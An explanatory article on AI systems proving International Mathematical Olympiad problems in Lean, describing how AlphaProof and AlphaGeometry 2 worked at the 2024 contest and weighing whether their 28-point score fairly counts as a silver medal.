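# Olympiad-level formal mathematics by AI: benchmarks, claims and how to judge them

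## What is a formal proof of an olympiad problem?

Olympiad-level formal mathematics is a branch of AI research in which a system writes proofs of competition problems in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step. Most of the problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students, and most recent systems write in a language called Lean. The subject became widely known in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry program, had solved four of that year's six IMO problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) later described the work in full in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* and reported that the score matched a silver medallist's.

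### The contest

Each country sends up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, with four and a half hours to solve the three problems in each. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

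People mark the solutions, using a scheme for each problem that a jury of national team leaders has approved beforehand. After the contest, each team's leader meets two coordinators, the official markers provided by the host, and they agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7 for each of the team's solutions. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.

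Most scores between 0 and 7 are given for incomplete work, and they can decide medals. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists one contestant with scores of 7, 7, 0, 7, 7 and 1, a total of 29, which was exactly the gold cut-off. Without the one point on Problem 6, the contestant would have won silver. A teammate with three complete solutions and one point on another problem finished on 22, one point short of silver.

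Each year, the jury sets the medal cut-offs after the scores are in. Medals should go to no more than half of the contestants, unless two thirds of the jury vote otherwise, with gold, silver and bronze roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) explains that since 2015 the jury has voted using charts that show only how many medals of each colour would result, not the scores, which makes it harder for leaders to vote for their own students. In 2026 the jury gave out 349 medals among 666 contestants.

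The cut-offs therefore depend on how hard the exam is and how strong the contestants are. In the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, the gold cut-off ranges from 24 points in 2021 to a perfect 42 in 1987. The last column below shows the medal that four complete solutions, with no points on the other problems, would have earned.

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Medal for 28 points |
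|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 | Gold |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | Silver |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | Silver |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | Silver |

### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and then checks them. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean are examples. Lean's users have built Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems, so a new proof can cite a standard inequality instead of deriving it from the axioms.

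Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly in the programming sense, and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. For example, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is then a function that takes such a pair and returns it in reverse order.

People rarely write proof terms by hand for hard problems. Users and AI systems usually write tactics instead, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. At each step, Lean displays a proof state, which lists the available facts and the remaining goals. A tactic either fails or replaces a goal with new ones, possibly none. The proof is complete when no goals remain. The word `sorry` marks a gap that the user has yet to fill.

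Some tactics are large, complicated programs that may contain bugs. But a tactic's output has to pass through the kernel, a small program that, according to Lean's reference manual, only checks proof terms. The worst a faulty tactic can produce, in the words of Lean's *Tactic Proofs*, is "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof". The same holds for a faulty AI system, whose wild guesses and failed attempts don't weaken a proof the kernel has accepted.

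The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that this check cannot determine whether the statement is the one its author intended. A misformalization, a formal statement that compiles but differs from the original problem, can still have a valid proof.

### One problem, line by line

Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO supposes four real numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 whose sum is 1, and asks for a proof that

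(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof found a formal proof of it two tactics long, which Hubert and colleagues printed in their supplementary information. The file begins by importing Mathlib. The original wording follows as a comment, which Lean ignores, and then comes the formal statement:

| In Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem imo_2020_p2` | A name for the result |
| `(a b c d : ℝ)` | The four letters stand for real numbers |
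| `(hba : b ≤ a)` | b is at most a; `hba` is a label, so that the proof can refer to this hypothesis |
| `(hcb : c ≤ b)` | c is at most b |
| `(hdc : d ≤ c)` | d is at most c |
| `(hd : 0 < d)` | The smallest number is positive, and so all four are |
| `(habcd : a + b + c + d = 1)` | The numbers add up to 1 |
| `(a + 2*b + 3*c + 4*d) * …` | The first factor of the quantity to bound |
| `… a^a * b^b * c^c * d^d < 1` | The remaining factors, and the bound |
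| `:= by` | A proof by tactics starts here |

Anyone who knows the notation can compare this with the original by eye. Few olympiad problems translate so directly.

The first tactic, `have'`, adds a fact to the proof state. The fact comes from a Mathlib theorem with the long name `Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted`, the weighted form of the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. Given four non-negative numbers and four non-negative weights that sum to 1, it bounds the product of the numbers, each raised to the power of its weight, by their weighted average. AlphaProof used a, b, c and d both as the numbers and as the weights. With that choice the theorem reads

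aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

This is the one idea in the proof, and it removes the awkward exponents.

Lean will not apply the theorem until it has proofs that the numbers and weights are non-negative. For most of these proofs, AlphaProof used `linarith`, an automatic tactic for linear inequalities. To show 0 ≤ a, `linarith` assumes the opposite, a < 0, and searches for multiples of the known inequalities that add up to a contradiction. Here, adding one copy of each of a < 0, b − a ≤ 0, c − b ≤ 0, d − c ≤ 0 and −d < 0 is enough. The left-hand sides sum to 0, but the inequalities imply that the sum is less than 0. Mathlib's documentation describes the search routine, by default the simplex algorithm from linear programming, as an "untrusted oracle". The tactic verifies whatever multiples the routine returns and turns them into a proof term.

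The second tactic, `nlinarith`, finishes the proof. It extends `linarith` to some problems in which unknowns multiply each other. Before the search it adds new facts to the list: every square that occurs is non-negative, and any two known inequalities can be multiplied together. It then treats the products as if they were fresh unknowns and looks for a linear combination as before. The first factor in the problem shows why this can work. It equals

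(a − b) + 3(b − c) + 6(c − d) + 10d,

and the hypotheses make every piece non-negative. Multiplying each piece by the inequality from the first tactic and adding the results shows that the quantity in the problem is at most (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²). It remains to show that this is below 1.

AlphaProof also passed `nlinarith` a list of extra facts in square brackets. One entry supplies the last conditions that the theorem on means needs. The other four look odd. For instance, `pow_three (a-b)` is just the identity x³ = x·(x·x) with x = a − b, and it carries no information about the problem. It probably helps because it contains the square of a − b, which `nlinarith` then records as non-negative and multiplies by other facts. Lean may well combine the products differently from the sketch here. It repeats the search whenever someone compiles the file, and sends only the finished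 term to the kernel.

### The same proof on paper

A contestant could start with the same inequality between means but would have to write out the end. Since the four numbers sum to 1, so does the cube of their sum, and that cube expands to

a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d) + b²(3a + b + 3c + 3d) + c²(3a + 3b + c + 3d) + d²(3a + 3b + 3c + d) + 6(abc + abd + acd + bcd).

Each of the first four brackets is at least a + 2b + 3c + 4d. The first exceeds it by b − d, the second by 2a − b − d, the third by 2a + b − 2c − d and the fourth by 2a + b − 3d. These differences are all non-negative because of the ordering of the numbers. The final term is positive, so 1 is greater than (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²).

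This natural-language proof leaves small steps to the reader, such as expanding the cube, and a person has to decide whether those omissions are acceptable. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, marking is quick when a clean argument follows an expected route. A messy or unusual argument takes more work, and the markers have to agree on how large a gap is and how many points to deduct for it. A student who found the inequality between means and got no further might get a point or two if the marking scheme allowed it, but a Lean file that stops at the same place still has an open goal and doesn't prove the theorem.

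The written version has the advantage that markers read it against the original problem, so there is no translation into Lean to get wrong. It also shows why the result is true, whereas someone who reads the two Lean tactics learns which inequality to use but has to trust `nlinarith` for the rest. With the formal version, nobody has to rely on the writer's algebra being correct or on the marker staying attentive throughout.

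### Translating, answering, proving

The job is usually harder than the 2020 inequality suggests, because someone had already translated that problem into Lean and the problem states what to prove. Many olympiad problems instead ask the solver to "determine all" numbers or functions with some property. A headline that an AI "solved" such a problem may cover up to three tasks: translating the wording into a formal statement, finding the answer, and proving that the answer is right. For AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO, human experts translated the problems, a general-purpose language model proposed candidate answers, and AlphaProof eliminated the wrong ones and wrote the proofs.

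Finding the answer can be a large part of the difficulty. All five non-geometry problems at the 2025 IMO were "determine" problems, as Myers (2025) noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* when he published Lean versions of them. His files leave the solver to fill in both the answer and the proof. In the same discussion, Oktai Tatanov pointed out that the benchmarks developers usually used to test their provers already had the answer filled in.

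For example, the first problem of the 2000 Putnam competition for undergraduates concerns infinite lists of positive numbers with a fixed sum A, and asks what values the sum of their squares can take. The formal statement that AlphaProof received, which Hubert and colleagues print, already includes the answer, which is all values strictly between 0 and A². Proving this still takes real work, but a student in the exam must also find the answer.

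If a formal statement leaves the answer blank, a system can fill the gap by restating the question. For a problem that asks for all functions with a certain property, it could answer "the set of all functions with that property". The kernel would accept the one-line proof, but a human marker would give it no points. The checking program for Compfiles, a catalogue of competition problems in Lean, therefore prints the proposed answer for a person to judge. For Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, the printed answer is the set containing only the function 1/x.

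### The IMO Grand Challenge

In September 2019, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, publicly challenged the field to build an AI that could win an IMO gold medal (*IMO Grand Challenge*, 2019). The accompanying proposal, the IMO Grand Challenge, set out a "formal-to-formal" version of the contest, in which the system would receive each problem as a Lean statement and return a Lean proof. The kernel had to be able to check the proof within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a solution, and there was no partial credit. The system had the same four and a half hours per paper as a student, with no limit on hardware. It had to be open source, public before the first day of the contest, easy to reproduce, and cut off from the internet.

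Commelin (2019) immediately questioned the choice of judge in *F2F*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, asking half in jest how human judges could then say why the machine deserved its medal. Daniel Selsam, one of the organisers, replied that they had two conflicting aims. They wanted a scoring system that everyone would accept in advance, and feared a quarrel after the event if people did the marking. They also wanted proofs in the spirit of the olympiad. If a powerful decision procedure had won gold with incomprehensible low-level proofs, Selsam would have attributed that to a quirk of the test. The ten-minute limit was partly meant to exclude such proofs.

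It rules out little. `nlinarith` proves the second half of the 2020 problem by mechanical search, and such a proof would be allowed. Selsam also planned at first to restrict the library to theorems that contestants may cite, but dropped the restriction within two weeks. Floris van Doorn supported the change, arguing that university-level results do not make well-chosen IMO problems much easier.

In 2020 de Moura told Quanta Magazine that if Lean entered that year's contest, "we'd probably get a zero". AlphaProof's result four years later did not meet the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge, because the system was closed and spent two to three days on each problem it solved. The AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets set up after the Grand Challenge, requires systems to read the problems as students do and write solutions that an expert panel can grade, rather than work with formal statements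 and proofs.

The challenge's rules covered four things that any reported result depends on: the statements, the checker, the budget and the marker. The statements determine what the system had to prove and whether it also had to find the answer. Joseph Myers argued in 2025 that developers who report Lean results on the same contest without using a shared set of statements deserve criticism for evading comparison. The *IMO Lean formalization conventions* add that entrants who write their own statements may bias them. The checker is the proof assistant, including its library and whatever axioms and safeguards the developers apply. The budget includes hours, hardware and the number of attempts, but the 2019 rules limited only the hours. The marker turns proofs into points. For a "prove that" problem with an agreed statement, the kernel can do this alone, giving either 7 or 0. All other marking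 needs a person, and Google DeepMind (2024) reported that its markers in 2024 were the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and Myers.

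## What did AlphaProof do at the 2024 olympiad?

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game for one player. A position is a Lean proof state, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. Google DeepMind adapted the program from AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Both programs combine a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates how good a position is, with a search that tries the moves out. In AlphaProof, Lean rejects tactics that don't work and accepts a proof only when it is complete.

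At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof worked with human translators and two other AI systems. Google's language model Gemini guessed the answers, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Hubert and colleagues write that they developed the contest version of AlphaProof with a method "similar" to the one in their paper, so some settings below may differ from those used that July.

### The network

The network has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its encoder reads the proof state as Lean prints it, and its decoder then writes six candidate tactics. A separate output attached to the encoder estimates how much of the proof remains.

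That estimate, the value of a proof state, is minus the number of tactics needed to finish the proof, because each tactic subtracts one point. If the network predicts that ten more tactics are needed, the value is −10. A call to `nlinarith` subtracts the same one point as a trivial rewrite, however much work it does, so the scoring favours proofs that do a lot in each line.

### How the search picks a tactic

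The search builds a tree whose root is the theorem. Each branch is a tactic, and each further node is the proof state that the tactics above it produce. A simulation starts at the root and picks a tactic at every state until it reaches a new state at the edge of the tree. The network then suggests six tactics for that state. Lean runs them, and the search discards any that fail and merges any that lead to the same state. The network also estimates the new state's value, which the search uses to update its estimates for every tactic along the path.

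At each state s, the search picks the tactic a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q(s, a) | How promising the tactic looks: 0.99 to the power T − 1, where T is the estimated number of tactics to the end, counting this one |
| N(s, a) | How often the search has already taken this tactic from this state |
| Σ N(s, b) | The same count, added up over all tactics available at this state |
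| c(s) | The weight on exploration, which starts near 0.001 and grows as the search returns to the state |
| π | The probability that the network gave to the tactic |
| τ | A constant, 200, that flattens the differences between those probabilities |

Q is high for tactics that seem close to a finished proof. The rest of the formula adds a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that, from one state, the search has tried tactic A 98 times and tactic B twice. A seems to be 10 tactics from the end of the proof and B seems to be 20, so Q is 0.91 for A and 0.83 for B. If the factor with π is 1 for both, the bonus is about 0.003 for A and 0.107 for B, so the search tries B next. If that visit leaves B's estimate unchanged, B's bonus falls to about 0.08 and the search goes back to A.

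With τ at 200, the probabilities the network assigns to tactics hardly affect this choice. A probability of one in ten enters the formula as 0.99, and one in a million enters as 0.93. The network influences the search mainly through the six tactics it supplies and its estimates of the distance left. With the published settings, a state must be visited about 2,150 times before the network supplies six more tactics.

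AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt. It can return to any earlier state until it finds a proof or runs out of simulations, whereas a chess program cannot take back a move.

### Subgoals that must all succeed

Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals. To prove "P and Q", for example, AlphaProof has to prove both P and Q. It turns each subgoal into a separate proof state and joins these states at an "AND node". Every branch of an AND node has to succeed, whereas one successful branch is enough elsewhere in the tree.

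AlphaProof values an AND node by its longest branch, not the total of all its branches. A split into subgoals of 3 and 10 tactics has a smaller total than a split into 7 and 7 (13 against 14), but AlphaProof ranks the even split higher because its longest branch is 7 tactics instead of 10. Hubert and colleagues note that this encourages splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

The search also reverses its usual preference at these nodes by replacing Q with 1 − Q. It then favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, although an exploration bonus leads it to try the others too. This makes sense because any time spent on the easy subgoals is wasted if the hardest one turns out to be false.

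### Training on 80 million statements

The network first trained much like any language model, on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of public code and mathematics, from which the developers had removed all Lean code. It then learned to imitate Lean's users from 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics in Mathlib.

To get beyond imitation, AlphaProof needed a new statement to prove each time it practised, whereas every game of Go can start from the same empty board. People had written only a few thousand competition problems in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean (autoformalization). Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand as the first examples. The model then trained on problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and a low-powered AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the trusted one.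 Successful translations became further training examples, until there were about 70,000. Over the project, the translator turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements.

Many of these were misformalizations. In a test on 50 IMO problems shortly before the contest, the translator got 60% right with one attempt per problem, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors did little harm to the training, because a wrong translation is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For example, if a translation omits the condition that n is positive and the claim fails at n = 0, finding that counterexample is useful practice.

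AlphaProof therefore had to be able to both prove and disprove statements. A program called the matchmaker picked a statement and, with equal probability, assigned AlphaProof to prove it or to prove its negation. The matchmaker chose statements more often if they were new or if AlphaProof solved them only some of the time. It rarely returned to statements that AlphaProof proved every time, and never to those AlphaProof had disproved. The budget for an attempt started at 250 simulations and rose by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

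After each success, the network trained on the steps of the proof or disproof, learning to suggest those tactics and to predict how many remained. The system discarded failed attempts without training on them. As the network improved, the search solved harder statements, which provided better training data. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts.

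Hubert and colleagues report the computing time in TPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on one of Google's AI chips. Imitating Mathlib took about 10 TPU-days. The 80 million translations took about 100,000, and the reinforcement learning took another 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

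### Training again on a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which it trains further on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Failed attempts at the original problem don't improve the network, but AlphaProof can learn from the variants it manages to prove.

Gemini writes most of the variants, guided by 791 examples that each pair a problem with a variant. It may simplify the problem, generalize it, propose a lemma (an intermediate result), or look for an analogous problem. To simplify a question about all real numbers, for example, it might restrict the question to whole numbers. Another program makes systematic changes to the hypotheses and the goal. Promising variants then become the basis for new ones, for up to 15 rounds. Lean checks only that each variant is a well-formed statement, and AlphaProof has to determine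 whether it is true. This process produces hundreds of thousands of variants for one problem.

AlphaProof then runs the same training loop on the variants and the original problem, starting from the fully trained network. The number of simulations allowed for a statement starts lower, at 125, and doubles with each recent failure, so it reaches the limit of 16,000 after seven failures. Training on a problem stops once AlphaProof proves the original. By then the network is specialised for that problem and its variants. On benchmarks, this method solved many problems that longer searches had not, but it used far more computation.

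### The contest run

Google DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the IMO released the 2024 problems. If the company kept to this protocol, the main training can't have included the contest problems or their solutions. The company also arranged in advance for Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers to judge any solutions.

After the problems were released, Lean experts began translating the five non-geometry problems into Lean. The judges, whom the company had consulted about this, were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them.

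Problem 5 took the experts more than a day. A snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, and goes back to the start whenever it meets a hidden monster. The question is how many attempts it needs to be certain of getting across. To state this in Lean, one has to define a strategy, roughly a rule that takes everything Turbo has learned so far and returns the next path to try, and then express that the strategy works for every permitted arrangement of monsters. In the discussion that began with Wieser (2024), *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Myers warned that it would be easy to get this statement wrong without formalizing a solution as well. He finished his own formal solution that November, and it was longer than any IMO solution then in Mathlib's archive or Compfiles.

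As a side experiment, Google DeepMind also gave the problems to its automatic translator. The translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, but AlphaProof worked from the experts' versions.

Four of the five problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and the experts left the answer blank in the statement. The team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, for 500 candidate answers. They set it up to include the right answer even if that meant including many wrong ones, and it did so for all four problems. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes per candidate trying to disprove the statement with that answer filled in. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

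A wrong candidate answer can be easy to rule out, as Problem 1 shows. It asks for every real number α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The correct answer is the even integers (Chen, 2024, *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*). Suppose Gemini had proposed all integers. With α = 1 and n = 2, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2, so this single example rules out the candidate.

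Problem 6 concerns functions f from the rational numbers to themselves such that, for any x and y, at least one of the equations f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y and f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y) holds. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values for every such f, and the answer is 2. An example can rule out a guess that is too small. To rule out 5, however, AlphaProof would have to prove that no such function gives more than 4 values. Proving an upper bound of that kind is already a large part of the problem, which probably explains the 7%.

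If Gemini produced 500 different candidates for each problem, AlphaProof failed to refute about 5 wrong answers for Problem 1, 10 for Problem 2 and more than 460 for Problem 6. Hubert and colleagues write in the paper's main text that AlphaProof quickly refuted the vast majority of wrong candidates, but this fits only Problems 1 and 2. They do not explain how the team narrowed down the remaining candidates for Problem 6.

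AlphaProof then used TTRL to look for full proofs and found one for each of the three problems after two to three days. It did not solve Problems 3 and 5, the two in combinatorics. For Problem 5, Gemini's list included the right answer, but AlphaProof couldn't prove it.

### What the proofs looked like

Lean accepted the three proofs, but people found them strange. In the discussion that Wieser had opened, the mathematician Floris van Doorn called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". The solution to Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2. The base case contains the whole proof, so the induction step has nothing left to show. Another participant wondered whether AlphaProof should have been rewarded for shorter proofs. The 2025 paper showed that it was, through a one-point penalty for each tactic. Useless steps can still remain because the search stops at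 the first complete proof and does not go back to remove them.

AlphaProof's proof for Problem 2 contains the key idea of the human solutions, which is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. But its solution to Problem 6 is very brute-force, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. It repeatedly applies the condition on f and works through the many resulting cases, whereas people usually start by establishing general properties of the function. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, so AlphaProof's proof was a striking result even without an elegant idea.

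### AlphaGeometry 2 and Problem 4

AlphaProof did not attempt the geometry problem. Mathlib still lacked some concepts that olympiad geometry relies on, such as incircles, so many such problems were impractical even to state in Lean. Google DeepMind instead used AlphaGeometry 2, which has its own language for diagrams.

AlphaGeometry 2 alternates between deducing facts and adding to the diagram. A symbolic engine, which is a conventional program with fixed rules, derives new facts, such as equal angles or similar triangles, from the given ones. If it can't reach the required conclusion, a language model adds a new element to the diagram, usually a point, and the engine runs again with the extra facts.

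The language model learned to do this from artificial examples. According to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024), the developers of the original AlphaGeometry generated a large number of diagrams, let the engine work out what followed from each, and turned the results into theorems with proofs. For the new version, Google DeepMind used about ten times as much of this data and an engine about a hundred times faster. The new version also runs several searches together and shares results between them, according to Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Their system solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems set from 2000 to 2024, which was nearly all of the 88% that its language could express.

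Problem 4 asks for a proof that two angles in a diagram add up to 180°. The diagram contains a triangle ABC, the centre I of its inscribed circle, and the midpoint L of side AB. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI so that angle AEB is 90°, which places E on the circle with diameter AB and centre L. The new point links L to the line BI and creates the similar triangles needed to finish the proof. The program took 19 seconds after receiving the formal version of the problem.

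Later work suggests that this problem did not need a language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents HAGeo, a solver that uses rules of thumb to choose which points to add to a diagram. HAGeo also solved the problem within 20 seconds. On a set of 30 older IMO problems, even adding points at random was enough to solve 25, about as many as the original AlphaGeometry solved.

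### The judges' score

After Lean had checked AlphaProof's three proofs, Gowers and Myers judged them under the IMO's rules for awarding points and gave every solution full marks. Both had won gold medals as contestants. Myers also chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, and before the contest he had written Lean versions of all the non-geometry problems on the shortlist, so he was unusually well placed to judge whether a formal statement matched the original.

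| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

The total was 28 points, one short of the gold cut-off of 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The contestants had nine hours in all, which is one reason to question the comparison with a medallist.

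### What was public in 2024

Google DeepMind announced the result on 25 July 2024 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The announcement covered the score, the judges, the manual translation and the long running times. It also outlined AlphaProof's training, first on machine-translated problems and then on variants of the contest problems. The company published the three Lean proofs the same day, with human-added comments. Wieser confirmed in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) that the proofs in the Nature paper are effectively the same, without the comments.

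Most of the technical details stayed private for 16 months. On the day of the announcement, a reader asked Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, whether each step of the search was a tactic proposed by a transformer. He replied that this was probably among the details the company would release later, but confirmed that AlphaProof had received statements with the answers left blank. Within two days, people in the same discussion were citing Gowers's explanation on X that the system generated many possible answers and eliminated most of them with easy counterexamples. In October 2024, David Silver, one of the project's leaders, revealed in a talk that the search worked tactic by tactic and that Gemini had proposed the answers.

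| | Google DeepMind's announcement, July 2024 | Nature paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | People translated the problems by hand | Problem 5 took more than a day; the automatic translator got Problems 1, 2 and 6 right |
| Answers | The system determined the answers | Gemini proposed 500 candidates; AlphaProof refuted 99%, 98% and 7% of the wrong ones for Problems 1, 2 and 6 |
| Search | AlphaZero's method, applied to proof steps in Lean | The network's size, the selection formula and the rules for subgoals |
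| Training | About 1 million problems in ordinary language, and weeks of training | 80 million Lean statements, and about 180,000 TPU-days |
| Contest problems | Training on variants until a solution appeared | How the system made and used hundreds of thousands of variants |
| Time | Up to three days | Two to three days for each problem AlphaProof solved |
| Safeguards | Two named judges | Training and settings frozen before the problems came out |

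Google DeepMind (2025) had already given the figure of two to three days that July, when it announced its results from the next IMO.

Hubert and colleagues report how long the contest run took but not how many chips it used, so the total compute in TPU-days is unknown. The paper also appears to contradict itself about Problem 2 from 2024, which is marked as unsolved in a chart of results on past IMO problems even though the paper includes AlphaProof's proof of it. Thomas Moulin, a reader, asked about this in February 2026 in the discussion of the paper. The chart may show a separate benchmark run in which AlphaProof did not find a proof again.

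## Is a silver medal the right description of that result?

The score of Google DeepMind's programs was equivalent to a silver medallist's, as Hubert and colleagues wrote in 2025. Their wording is more careful than the company's 2024 announcement that the programs had reached "the same level as a silver medalist". The programs scored 28 points, between the cut-offs for silver (22) and gold (29), which the International Mathematical Olympiad and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024) both give. The medal did not depend on the jury's vote, because 28 points also earns silver under all the other boundaries Myers lists, which various formulas would have produced for 2024.

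The announcement's wording also suggests that the programs did what a silver medallist does, but the contestants worked under quite different conditions, some harder and some easier.

### Time

A contestant has nine hours for six problems, or an average of 1.5 hours each. AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved, which is 32 to 48 times as long. Minutes after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked in the discussion Wieser had opened whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. He added that the students would also have solved far more with that much time. Wieser joked that a medal probably has other requirements too, such as being human and under 20.

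Under the contest's time limit, only the geometry problem counts. It earns 7 points, which is not enough for a medal, although a contestant with one perfect solution receives an honourable mention.

Hubert and colleagues reply that earlier AI systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest IMO problems. This is a good argument that AlphaProof was a large advance, but it doesn't make solving problems in three days comparable with solving them in an afternoon.

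Hours are also an awkward measure for a computer because adding chips can shorten the wait. In the largest benchmark runs, AlphaProof used an average of 500 TPU-days per problem. Finishing that much work in three days takes about 170 chips, and finishing it in four and a half hours would take about 2,700 if the work divided perfectly. It wouldn't divide perfectly, because each round of training builds on the last, but a company with enough chips could still get closer to the time limit.

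### Translation

Contestants read the problems in their own language, whereas AlphaProof relied on experts to translate them into Lean. Translating Problem 5 took longer than a contestant gets for the whole exam.

The judges did not regard translation as the main concern, and Hubert and colleagues add that contestants may also receive translated exam papers. The comparison is only partly fair, because a Lean translation of the snail problem has to define the word "strategy", which a French translation can leave as vague as it was in English. A solver given a precise definition has less to work out. This help probably mattered little for the three problems AlphaProof solved, because the automatic translator also translated them correctly in the side experiment.

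That experiment did not cover Problem 4, the geometry problem, which people translated into AlphaGeometry 2's language. A strict rule against human translation would therefore exclude it and lower the score to 21, a bronze medal score and one point short of silver.

### Finding the answers

All three problems that AlphaProof solved ask for an answer as well as a proof. The mathematician Heather Macbeth asked whether the system had found the answers itself. Buzzard replied that it had, and that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if it had not.

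Gemini guessed up to 500 times per problem, but contestants also guess and cross things out on scrap paper, and they lose no marks for a wrong guess if they notice it in time. Gemini could also run Python code, which no contestant may do, but a rule against computers would disqualify any AI system, so it can't be used to judge how good one is.

The credit for Problem 6 is harder to defend, because Google DeepMind has not explained how the team picked the right answer from the many candidates that AlphaProof couldn't refute. If a person chose it, the system had help that no contestant gets, and a strict marker could disallow the problem, which would again bring the total to 21. If the team ran full proof attempts on many candidates, the answer was the system's own work, though it took more computation.

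### Many attempts at once

Contestants work alone, while an AI system can try many approaches at once and keep whichever succeeds. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objected to this practice in language models that generate several solutions and pick the strongest. She compared it to several students working independently and submitting only their best solution.

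The British team's results show how much such pooling can be worth. Two of its silver medallists in 2024 had these scores:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant A | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
| Contestant B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Better script on each problem | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 32 |

Together they would have won gold by three points, without solving anything new.

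Lean verifies whether AlphaProof has a complete proof without any human judgement, so nobody at Google DeepMind had to pick the best of several doubtful solutions. AlphaProof still had the advantage of many attempts, but how much this helped is unknown because the company did not publish what a single search would have scored.

### Two programs

AlphaProof alone would have scored 21 points and earned a bronze medal, and AlphaGeometry 2 alone would have scored 7 points and earned an honourable mention. Many short accounts are therefore wrong to say that AlphaProof reached silver-medal level.

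A system can reasonably have several parts, and deciding which program should get the geometry problem takes little insight. But contestants have to switch between subjects themselves, and some problems mix them. Joseph Myers, one of the two judges, listed a uniform treatment of geometry among the remaining goals, along with results under limits on time and computation. In February 2025 he suggested letting AlphaProof call AlphaGeometry for the geometric parts of a problem, since a separate geometry language would always fail to cover some future problem that links geometry to another subject.

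### Unfinished work and formal proof

Other conditions worked against the programs. Contestants, for example, can earn points for incomplete solutions. Contestant A in the table had four perfect solutions and no other points, the same total as the programs, and won silver. A teammate who also had four perfect solutions earned two more points on Problem 3 and one on Problem 6, and won gold with 31.

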